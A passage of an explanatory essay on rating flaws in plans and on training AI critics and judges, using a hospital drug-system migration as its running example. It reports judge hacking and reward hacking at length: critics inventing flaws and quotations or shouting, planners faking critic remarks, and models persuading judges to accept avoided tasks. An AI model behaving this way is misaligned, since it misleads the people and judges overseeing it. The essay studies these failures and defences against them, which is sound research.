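Many organisations use a simpler tool, the *risk matrix*, which is a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a colour in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, on a two-by-two grid divided at a 50% chance and a $500,000 loss, a 60% chance of losing $600,000 falls in the highest-risk cell. A 40% chance of losing $1 million falls in a lower-rated cell, although its expected loss is larger ($400,000 compared with $360,000).

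| Flaw | Chance | Loss | Cell | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 49% | $490,000 | unlikely, minor | $240,100 |
| Y | 51% | $10,000 | likely, minor | $5,100 |

The matrix ranks Y above X, although X's expected loss is 47 times as large. More cells would reduce the error but not remove it. Cox also proved that when severe events tend to be rare and frequent events tend to be mild, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Claims B and C fit that pattern, since B is unlikely and dangerous while C is likely and much less harmful. The hospital is better off with rough estimates of the actual chance and loss, even if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three.

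### Schemes for flaws in AI systems

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied four existing schemes for rating vulnerabilities, including CVSS and SSVC, to 56 attacks on language models. Three language models rated the attacks, and people verified the results. The scores hardly varied between attacks, so they would be of little use for deciding what to fix first. This may be partly because the researchers averaged the three models' ratings and rounded them, which removes some of the variation.

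OWASP, a non-profit best known for its guidance on web security, published a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System in 2025. The system combines a CVSS score with ratings of ten features that can make a flaw in an AI agent more harmful, such as how much the agent does without approval and whether it keeps memory between tasks.

These schemes rate attacks on an AI system, but a flaw in a plan can do harm without an attacker or a fault in the system that wrote it. How much an AI can do without supervision matters for plans too. If an AI agent carries out the migration and can delete the old database without asking anyone, staff have less chance to notice a mistake, so most flaws in the plan become more serious.

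### Rating claims A, B and C

CVSS gives strange results for claim B, the misread liquid doses. The impact on integrity is clearly high, but an analyst would also have to rate the attacker's proximity and access, and claim B involves no attacker. With low attack complexity, unchanged scope and no effect on confidentiality or availability, the score is 7.5 if the imaginary attacker can act over the network without privileges or a user's help, and 5.0 if the attacker needs local access, low privileges and a user's help.

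The hospital could instead define its own levels by what could happen to patients. Low might mean extra work for staff, Medium a late dose or extra monitoring, High a possible lasting injury, and Critical a possible death. The rating measures how serious the flaw would be if it were real and its stated conditions occurred. For claim A, that means rating the flaw as if a rollback happens and including the 10% chance of one separately in the calculation.

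| Claim | Rating | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A: rollback loses orders | High | Low, if the paper log is complete and staff re-enter everything |
| B: liquid doses misread | Critical | Medium, if staff reliably catch the wrong doses |
| C: night staff skip the double-check | Low | Critical, if misread doses are reaching the wards |

A test can settle whether claim B is true, but judging how serious the flaw is requires predicting what people will do. A nurse who sees 50 millilitres where 5 would be normal may well stop and ask. But if a baby needs 5 milligrams, or half a millilitre, the same mistake produces 5 millilitres. That is also a tenfold overdose, yet it is an ordinary teaspoonful. The error is hardest to spot for the smallest patients, and somebody who knew only the software would probably miss this.

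A critic could also argue that claim A is Critical. A lost order might be for a drug that prevents blood clots, the patient might miss several doses, and a clot might be fatal. Each step is possible, so the pharmacist has to estimate how often the whole chain would happen. Suppose a rollback loses 60 orders, 5% of them are for drugs where a missed dose is dangerous, staff overlook a tenth of those until it is too late, and one in 50 of the overlooked ones causes a lasting injury. The expected number of lasting injuries per rollback is

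$$60 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.006$$

For claim B, suppose the wards handle 300 liquid doses before anyone finds the fault, staff catch 99% of the errors, and one overdose in ten causes a lasting injury. That gives

$$300 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.3$$

which is 50 times as many. All of these numbers are guesses, and the 99% is the shakiest. But for claim B to be no worse than claim A, staff would have to catch all but 2 in every 10,000 wrong doses. The pharmacist can therefore be confident that B is the more serious claim without knowing the real figure.

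The harm in claim C depends heavily on claim B, so the pharmacist should rate claim C twice, once for each possible verdict on claim B.

### Why critics rate too high

Payments for reporting vulnerabilities typically rise with severity, as Feng and colleagues point out, and reporters routinely describe what a flaw *could* lead to. Suppose a company pays $200 for a Low flaw and $2,000 for a High one. A critic finds a Low flaw and expects a 30% chance of persuading the judge that it is High. If the judge simply corrects the rating when persuasion fails, the critic can expect

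$$0.3 \times \$2{,}000 + 0.7 \times \$200 = \$740$$

for exaggerating, compared with $200 for honesty. Even a 5% chance of success would be worth another $90. The same calculation applies to an AI critic if its training reward depends on the severity that a judge accepts.

The critic can exaggerate a flaw without lying. If it chooses the worst believable outcome at each step, as in the argument about blood clots, every sentence will be defensible. The planner has an incentive to understate the flaw, and so may a maintainer who would rather not announce another serious vulnerability.

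A judge who assumes the worst whenever information is missing gives the critic more reason to leave facts out, because omissions can then raise the rating. For example, a critic who knows that the wards keep a paper log has a good reason not to mention it.

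## How critics learn to persuade the judge

A critic that is rewarded for high severity ratings has an incentive to exaggerate real flaws. If it is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a plan, it also has an incentive to invent flaws.

### What a critic earns by disputing a sound plan

Suppose a company trains an AI critic by giving it 1 point when the judge rejects a plan and 0 points when the judge accepts it. The critic examines a plan that happens to be sound. If it concedes this, the judge will almost certainly accept the plan. If it makes a spurious claim instead, the judge will uphold the claim at some rate $f$. On average, the critic earns

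$$\text{conceding} \approx 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{disputing} = f$$

Disputing pays better whenever $f$ is above zero, so the incentive disappears only if the judge never upholds a spurious claim.

Suppose a critic scores one point for each claim the judge upholds, and the judge upholds 90% of real flaw claims and 10% of spurious ones. If 50 of 1,000 plans are flawed, a critic that reports every real flaw and nothing else scores 45 points, while one that also disputes the sound plans scores 140. If the planner improves until only 10 plans in 1,000 are flawed, the honest critic scores 9 points and the one that disputes every plan scores 108. Spurious claims therefore make up a larger share of the critic's possible score as the planner improves.

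Training also tends to raise $f$, which is an average over many kinds of false claim. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many critiques, the judge's verdicts determine their rewards, and training makes the kinds that earned higher rewards more likely. Suppose the judge upholds 5% of false claims about unclear wording but 40% of false claims about missing steps. A growing share of the critic's false claims will be about missing steps, and $f$ will rise towards 40%. At that rate, disputing every plan earns 425 points when 50 plans are flawed, and only 11% of the claims the judge upholds are real, compared with 32% when $f$ was 10%.

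*Judge hacking* means winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A critic can learn to do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earned points.

The critic still has a good reason to report real flaws, which earn 0.9 points each here, but it no longer has any reason to admit that it found none. Critics without such training may behave better. Elasky and colleagues studied debates without it and found that, in the pairings where debate helped, judges rejected correct answers about as often with a critic as without one.

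### Harsh critics and better planners

In 2026, two teams trained critics to persuade the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind and compares it with one by Lennie Wells and colleagues. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) In both experiments, the planner solved mathematics problems with known answers. The judge never saw the answers, so the researchers could use them to measure how often it was wrong.

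Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as both planner and critic on competition problems, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. In a version where the critic had the last word, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps of training, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Often it first agreed with the solution and attacked only in its final statement, when the planner could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen3-30B was also the judge.

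Yet the planner's solutions kept getting more accurate. With the weak judge, the planner ended up better than one trained without a critic, but worse than one trained on the correct answers. The team ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

A planner can improve under a badly misled judge because training depends on which solutions earn more than others. Suppose half the planner's solutions are correct, and the critic's attacks change the judge's behaviour as follows (the figures are invented):

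| | Before the critic's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts correct solutions | 90% | 20% |
| Judge accepts wrong solutions | 60% | 5% |
| Accepted solutions that are correct | 60% | 80% |
| Rejected solutions that are wrong | 80% | 54% |

Correct solutions receive more reward than wrong ones in both columns, so training still favours them. But rejection is now almost no evidence that a particular solution is wrong, since half of all solutions were wrong anyway. A solution that is accepted despite such attacks is more likely to be correct than an accepted solution was before.

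### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both planner and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they left unchanged. On its own, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The planner started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The judge voted eight times on each solution after reading it and the critique. If a share $r$ of the votes favoured the planner, the planner earned $r$ and the critic earned $1-r$. With six of the eight votes for the planner, the planner earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The critic therefore gained from every vote it won, even when most votes went to the planner.

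For comparison, the researchers trained one planner with the judge but no critic, and another by checking its final answers against the correct ones. These are the highest accuracies each method reached on problems held back from training:

| Source of the planner's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers:

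$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the planner's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy from falling is valuable to them.

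The planner without a critic had learned to hack the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. In one, the planner had to count the orders in which a secretary might type some letters and wrongly assumed the secretary would always type the last letter first. It then added remarks from an imaginary critic who found no flaws. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer. During training, the judge's typical assessment shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

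Adding a real critic largely prevented this behaviour, but the critic developed habits of its own. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Some of its objections were sound. In one case it noticed that the planner's answer depended on a value the variables could never reach, and the judge checked this and agreed. At other times it quibbled about the wording of a problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These quibbles seldom won a majority, but they sometimes won a few votes, and each vote increased the critic's reward.

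The critic's instructions didn't prevent the quibbling. One version told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", whose job included confirming correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against the planner. After training, critics given either instruction behaved the same way.

But training doesn't always teach a model to ignore a bad instruction. When the researchers told the planner to give wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems instead, because wrong answers usually lost. When they told a critic to mislead a weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training. The derivation above suggests that the critic kept obeying because, unlike the planner, it didn't lose points by doing so.

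### Limits on the critic's words

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. In an accompanying blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the planner's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

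The researchers tried limiting the critic's arguments to 50, 100 and 150 words, and deducted points in proportion to any excess. Its private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the planner's accuracy held up.

A word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Claim A takes only 24 words: "Enter an order at 00:05 on a copy of the system, run the rollback script and look for the order. It will be gone." Claim C needs evidence from other hospitals, the November rota and an explanation of how the new software handles a second login, most of which wouldn't fit in 150 words. The hospital could limit the length of the argument but not the evidence attached to it, though long attachments might sway a judge the way long critiques can. Neither team tested this.

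Two other ways of making the judge's task easier failed, even without a critic. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the planner learned to hack the judge faster. Making the planner write in short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the hacking eventually became worse.

### Rebuttals before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on what the debaters told it.

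The critic took advantage of the weakened judge by routinely inventing quotations from the planner's solution or falsely claiming that the planner had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. The critic's valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes. Even so, having a critic was better than having none, because the planner hacked the judge very quickly without one.

Letting the planner reply helped further by making the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, and the planner became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In one debate, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a correct step. The planner explained the step, and the judge accepted the solution. But the planner also learned to write its rebuttals in capital letters and accuse the critic of misconduct. With the normal judge, preliminary tests found no benefit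 from a rebuttal.

A head pharmacist who can't read the scripts is more like the weakened judge, so a reply from the planner may be worth having. The pharmacist can also easily catch an invented quotation, without any expertise, by searching the plan for the quoted words or having software do so before anyone reads the critique.

### A critic rewarded for the truth

Kenton and colleagues tried to solve the problem by rewarding the critic only when the judge accepted a correct solution or rejected a wrong one. The solutions came from a planner that they no longer trained. The critic's reward rose, but only slowly.

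They also trained a critic to say whether each solution was correct, and rewarded it for being right, with no judge to persuade. It learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too unlikely to change its verdict, but they haven't tested either explanation.

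The task may also have been unusually hard. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer, so even after seeing a real error, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem again. Deciding only whether the rollback script loses an order takes less work.

### Comparing the two experiments

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
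|---|---|---|
| Planner and critic | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Largely within the planner's ability at the start | Harder for the planner |
| Limit on writing | 768 tokens, including reasoning | Critiques of up to 50–150 words, with unlimited private reasoning |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Much less accurate | Fairly stable |
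| Planner's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then stayed near its peak |

The experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one judge remained reliable. The short critiques probably helped at Google DeepMind, and the more capable judge may have helped too.

The planner improved in both, which is mainly what the researchers designed debate training to achieve. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that developers would keep only the planner's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They would consider the procedure to be working if the planner's answers improved, even if the critic lied.

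But the hospital has one migration plan, and the head pharmacist wants to know whether claim A is true of it. A critic that improves the next hundred plans by attacking all of them equally is little help with that. Judging by the invented figures above, a pharmacist who has to use such a critic should trust a plan somewhat more if it survives the attacks, but demand a witness before upholding any of the critic's claims.

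### Which of the judge's errors a model exploits first

Most research on exploitable judges is about models that write answers rather than critiques. It is still relevant to critics, because both kinds of model receive rewards that depend on a fallible judge's verdict.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven different AI judges. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as nearly empty ones, that some judges accept as correct. Before each run they calculated what they call the *exposure* of each kind:

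$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model writes it} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

A judge might accept 90% of one kind of worthless answer, but if the model writes that kind only once in 1,000 attempts, it earns about 0.9 rewards per 1,000 attempts. If the judge accepts 60% of a second kind and the model writes it once in 100 attempts, that kind earns 6 rewards per 1,000 attempts. Training therefore reinforces the second kind sooner, although the judge rejects a larger share of it.

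The model exploited one of the judge's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind of answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The model almost never wrote such answers naturally, so Lyu and colleagues had to add examples to its earlier training. In four more runs, they blocked one kind of answer with a fixed rule. The model exploited a different kind each time, and they correctly forecast which kind in three of the four.

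A hospital could estimate how often its critic persuades the judge of false claims by collecting the flaws the critic alleged in old plans that worked, sorting them by type and counting how many of each type the judge upheld. A type of false claim that the critic makes often and the judge upholds fairly often is more worrying than a rare one that the judge always upholds.

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the model seldom solved. Training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced each in proportion to how far its reward exceeded the average. If a share $q$ of the attempts earned a reward, each successful one received a weight of

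$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 2.5 when one attempt in eight succeeds and about 0.5 when six in eight do. A worthless answer that succeeds therefore gains little on an easy problem, where several correct answers also earn rewards, but gains more on a hard problem, where it may be the only one that succeeds.

If developers trained a critic in the same way, sound plans would have the same effect as hard problems. A sound plan has no real flaw to report, so any critique of it that earns a reward must be spurious, and training would reinforce that critique strongly. This suggests that a critic trained mostly on sound plans would learn to hack the judge faster, but nobody has tested this prediction on critics.

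### How well stronger judges resist

Using a larger model as the judge, or several models, helps less than one might expect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, using its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model had to answer without much working, so only about 20% of its answers were correct. Training left that figure unchanged but raised the share of answers the model approved from 72% to 94%.

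Zhou then showed the answers to other judges, which had played no part in the training. This table gives the share of wrong answers that each one accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (supplied the reward) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

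The model had learned to make mistakes that look convincing to AI judges in general. A panel that accepted an answer only when all its members agreed still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The judge did much better when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. Qwen3-4B then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, whereas telling it to recompute the answer while judging had left the rate at 71.9%. But the judge must be able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, the smallest judge got slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

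This is another reason for the head pharmacist to write down a first judgement before reading the critic's case. But a whole migration plan has no single correct version to compare with, and Zhou leaves such open-ended tasks to future research.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict also have weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general requests, using small judges that imitated a larger one. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the larger judge about equally often in an ordinary test, but had very different effects in training. Models trained with non-reasoning judges earned increasingly high scores from those judges, while the larger judge's ratings of them kept falling.

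Models trained with reasoning judges also scored well with the larger judge, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that the models had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was appropriate. A small Llama model using this strategy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, and it ranked above several far more capable models. Even careful testing on a fixed set of claims won't show a hospital how an adjudicator handles a critic that has had thousands of chances to find the adjudicator's weaknesses.

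In the study by Lyu and colleagues, a judge's size and accuracy didn't reliably predict how hard it was to fool either. The smallest judge, a model specialised in comparing answers, was almost impossible to fool, and no model exploited it. In another pair of judges, the more accurate one was easier to exploit. But all of these judges were given the correct answer, which a judge of plans never has.

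These experiments mostly used small models, and today's best judges are much more capable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still suspect that a model trained strongly enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's errors unless something in the training counteracts this. They suspect this because it happened in every set-up they tried without a critic.

### Choosing the most persuasive claim

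The hospital can create a similar pressure by accident, even though it won't train its own critic. Zhou had a model write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and picked the ones an AI judge rated highest. The share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's approval rate and that share grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. If the hospital collects 16 objections and asks an AI judge to choose the most convincing, it may likewise select for persuasiveness more than truth.

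Researchers disagree about whether a critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, which also selected among samples instead of training a model, found that adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking by the planner on programming tasks and formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave no measurable further benefit, though Arcadia Alignment used few problems and says a benefit might appear under stronger optimisation. If the result holds more widely, developers could get much of the benefit of debate without training a critic to win. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where critics that didn't learn alongside the planner did no better than having no critic.

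Training models to win can also make judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found this in debates about long texts. They found no such improvement when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. In each debate, the judge heard one trained model defend the right answer and another defend a wrong one. A planner that can't reply to its critic has less chance to defend a sound plan, which may partly explain why this older result looks more encouraging.

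### Human judges and real plans

All the judges in these training experiments were AI models. Human judges might resist shouting and invented quotations better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did, or they might tire after reading many objections and start to trust confident language.

There is little direct evidence about human judges. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback had taught models to mislead human evaluators. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a failed attempt to replicate some of their simulated results. When the replicators made the set-up more realistic, the hacking disappeared and training raised accuracy to over 70%. The question is still open because they studied only one setting. Neither study trained a critic to find flaws in plans.

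Plans may be harder to judge than mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to have much more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer to check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. A planner and critic that already shared an unwanted goal could cooperate to fool the judge. In these experiments, one model played both roles.

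Judge hacking would also be harder to notice with real plans. The researchers detected it by comparing verdicts with known answers, which real plans lack. Developers would see only that the judge was upholding more of the critic's claims, whether the critic was finding more real flaws or inventing more convincing ones.

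## Rewarding critics so that truth pays

A critic rewarded only according to the judge's verdicts learns to persuade the judge. To reward truth, designers must base at least part of the reward on something other than the judge's impression. They have tried several methods, which differ in what they reward, who determines whether a flaw is real, and how a critic could cheat.

The reward can be points in training, money for a person or company, or repeat business. If a hospital awards points to a model that has finished training, the model won't behave better as a result, but the hospital can use the points to decide which critic to hire again.

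### Planted flaws

Someone who deliberately puts a flaw into a piece of work knows that it exists and where it is. OpenAI used such flaws to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explained each one as if they had caught it in review. In one example, the original code made several separate lists, while the altered code made several references to a single list, so changing one changed them all. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

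The contractor who had planted the bug then ranked three AI-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would score highly. CriticGPT's reward therefore still came from an estimate of human opinion, but the contractors knew about at least one real bug when they gave their rankings.

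Raters agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive, quibbled or invented a problem. A rater can check for the planted bug just by comparing the critique with a description of it, but judging overall quality means verifying every claim, looking for missed bugs and deciding how much each one matters. Two raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and the researchers suspect these noisier ratings were the reason.

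CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made.

Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments but seldom added any, and they caught about as many bugs as it did. Their main contribution was apparently removing false claims.

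McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it alleged a problem, a second rater agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group. Some of the 24% may also be mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about an invented bug.

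Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program out of two written for a hard competition problem, without running either. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

### Finding more flaws or inventing fewer

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include a real bug, and also more likely to include a spurious one. OpenAI could adjust this balance after training. For each piece of code, the system produced 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

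$$\text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Suppose one critique makes two comments and has a predicted rating of 1.0, while another makes five and has a predicted rating of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance was best.

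OpenAI's next code reviewer, part of its Codex programming tools, was meant for engineers at work, and its developers chose fewer false alarms at the cost of missing some bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that people stop using a noisy reviewer. They want a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. If $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ the saving if it is, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the damage done by a false alarm, this means

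$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose the hospital spends $200 checking each claim, and a false alarm does another $800 of damage because staff take the next warning less seriously. A critic should mention a flaw that would cost $2,000 only if the chance that it is real exceeds 36%. For claim B, the misread liquid doses, catching the flaw would save $1 million, so the threshold is 0.1%. If the hospital told its critic to report only flaws the critic was fairly sure of, it would never hear about claim B.

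By late 2025, authors were changing their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. That is a useful sign but weak evidence that the comments were correct, because making a change can be quicker than disputing it. The figure also does not account for bugs that the reviewer did not report. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

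They set a different standard for the automated checks used to train code-writing models. Those checks can be over-sensitive, since no engineer has to read the false alarms. This fits the debate experiments, in which a planner improved even with a critic that judged nearly everything flawed.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Some skill at finding planted flaws carries over to natural ones. CriticGPT beat a comparably trained version of ChatGPT on both kinds of bug. But its advantage over the ordinary ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues also found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted.

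*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two kinds of flaw directly in code that describes computer chips. Twelve AI models reviewed 42 designs, each in three versions: a correct one, one with a real bug made by an AI code generator, and one with a bug planted by a program that changed a single operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas the real bugs were part of code written to look right. CriticGPT's contractors planted subtler bugs, so the gap may have been smaller in that study.

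A critic's score can also depend on errors in the answer key. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy designs that worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. A hospital that plants a flaw by deleting the step that exports recent orders should likewise check that no other step exports them.

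A critic's reward should depend on naming the planted flaw, because a critic that calls every plan flawed will also call the altered plans flawed. On Mahmud's full set of 114 designs, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy versions buggy, but correctly explained only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct versions.

The hospital could score the critic on the same pairs of original and altered plans that it uses to test an adjudicator. The critic would get one point for naming the planted flaw in the altered plan and lose one for alleging the same flaw in the original. A critic that always alleged the flaw would score zero. But this leaves the critic's other claims unscored, and some of those may describe real flaws that nobody planted.

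More natural flaws might make better training material. In *BugPilot* (2025), AI agents add features to software, and the researchers keep the changes that accidentally break existing tests. Models trained to repair these accidental bugs did 2% better than models trained on deliberate ones, with half as many training examples. Someone could do the same with plans by giving a planner a slightly outdated description of the hospital's database and keeping the plans that fail in a rehearsal. Nobody seems to have trained critics of plans this way.

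### Random audits

The hospital can't plant flaws in the plan that it is about to use, but it can have an expert audit a random share of the claims that the judge upholds. Let $r$ be the critic's reward for an upheld claim, $L$ the extra penalty if an audit finds the claim false, $a$ the share of upheld claims that the hospital audits, and $e$ the share of false claims that auditors miss. A critic that gets a spurious claim past the judge keeps $r$ unless an auditor catches it, which happens with probability $a(1-e)$. If caught, it loses $r$ and pays $L$ as well. On average it earns

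$$r - a(1-e)(r+L)$$

Spurious claims stop paying when this is zero or less, which means

$$a \ge \frac{r}{(1-e)(r+L)}$$

With $r = 1$, $L = 4$ and $e = 0.1$, the hospital has to audit about 22% of upheld claims. If the judge has upheld 140 claims, that is about 31 audits. With a penalty of 19 instead of 4, about eight would be enough.

The judge's error rate doesn't appear in the formula because the critic is neither rewarded nor penalized for a rejected claim. The rule therefore works even if the judge is easy to fool, as long as the auditors aren't. It is similar to, but simpler than, what economists call *costly state verification*, a term from Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on lenders who must pay to find out what a borrower earned. Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a larger punishment can deter with fewer checks.

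Auditors also make mistakes at honest critics' expense. If they wrongly condemn a share $d$ of true claims, a true claim that the judge upholds earns on average

$$r - a\,d\,(r+L)$$

With $d = 0.1$ and the 22% audit rate, the average reward for a true claim is 0.89 instead of 1. At the minimum audit rate, this average is always $r(1 - d/(1-e))$, whatever the penalty. But a larger penalty makes the reward riskier. With $L = 4$, a critic loses 4 points on about one true claim in 45. With $L = 99$ and the lower audit rate that this allows, a critic loses 99 points on one true claim in 900, and a small security firm may refuse to take part.

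A critic has more to lose when it isn't sure its claim is true. The next table keeps $r = 1$, $L = 4$ and both error rates at 10%, and covers only claims that the judge would uphold.

| Audit rate | True claim earns | False claim earns | Reporting pays if the chance of truth exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.89 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.75 | −1.25 | 62.5% |
| 100% | 0.50 | −3.50 | 87.5% |

At the minimum rate, a critic loses nothing by reporting every slight suspicion. At a rate of 50%, a critic that thinks claim B has a 10% chance of being true won't report it, even though the hospital badly wants to hear it.

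The hospital can avoid this by letting the critic attach a probability to each claim. The critic's reward is the head pharmacist's Brier score (squared error) minus its own. Suppose the pharmacist gave claim B a 1% chance of being true and the critic says 10%. If the claim is true, the pharmacist's squared error is 0.98 and the critic's is 0.81, so the critic gains 0.17. If it is false, the critic loses 0.01. A critic that believes 10% expects a small gain, and can't increase it by stating a different probability. The hospital still has to check a random sample of claims to find out which are true.

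The auditors' error rate is the weakest part of the formula. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific criticisms, GPT-5.4 accepted 36% of the invalid ones. With that error rate, the minimum audit rate would rise from 22% to 31%. A critic can also concentrate on claims that auditors find hard to check. If auditors miss 60% of false claims about staffing, the hospital has to audit half of all staffing claims. If they miss more than 80%, a penalty of 4 is too small to deter false claims even if the hospital audits every staffing claim.

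### Paying for repairs

A critic can instead be rewarded when someone uses its critique to improve the work, so nobody has to score the critique itself. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three such rewards with small models on school mathematics problems. One model answered, a critic commented, and the first model revised its answer. An answer key showed which answers were correct.

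| Answer before → after revision | Pay for a correct revision | Pay for the change | Pay mainly for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

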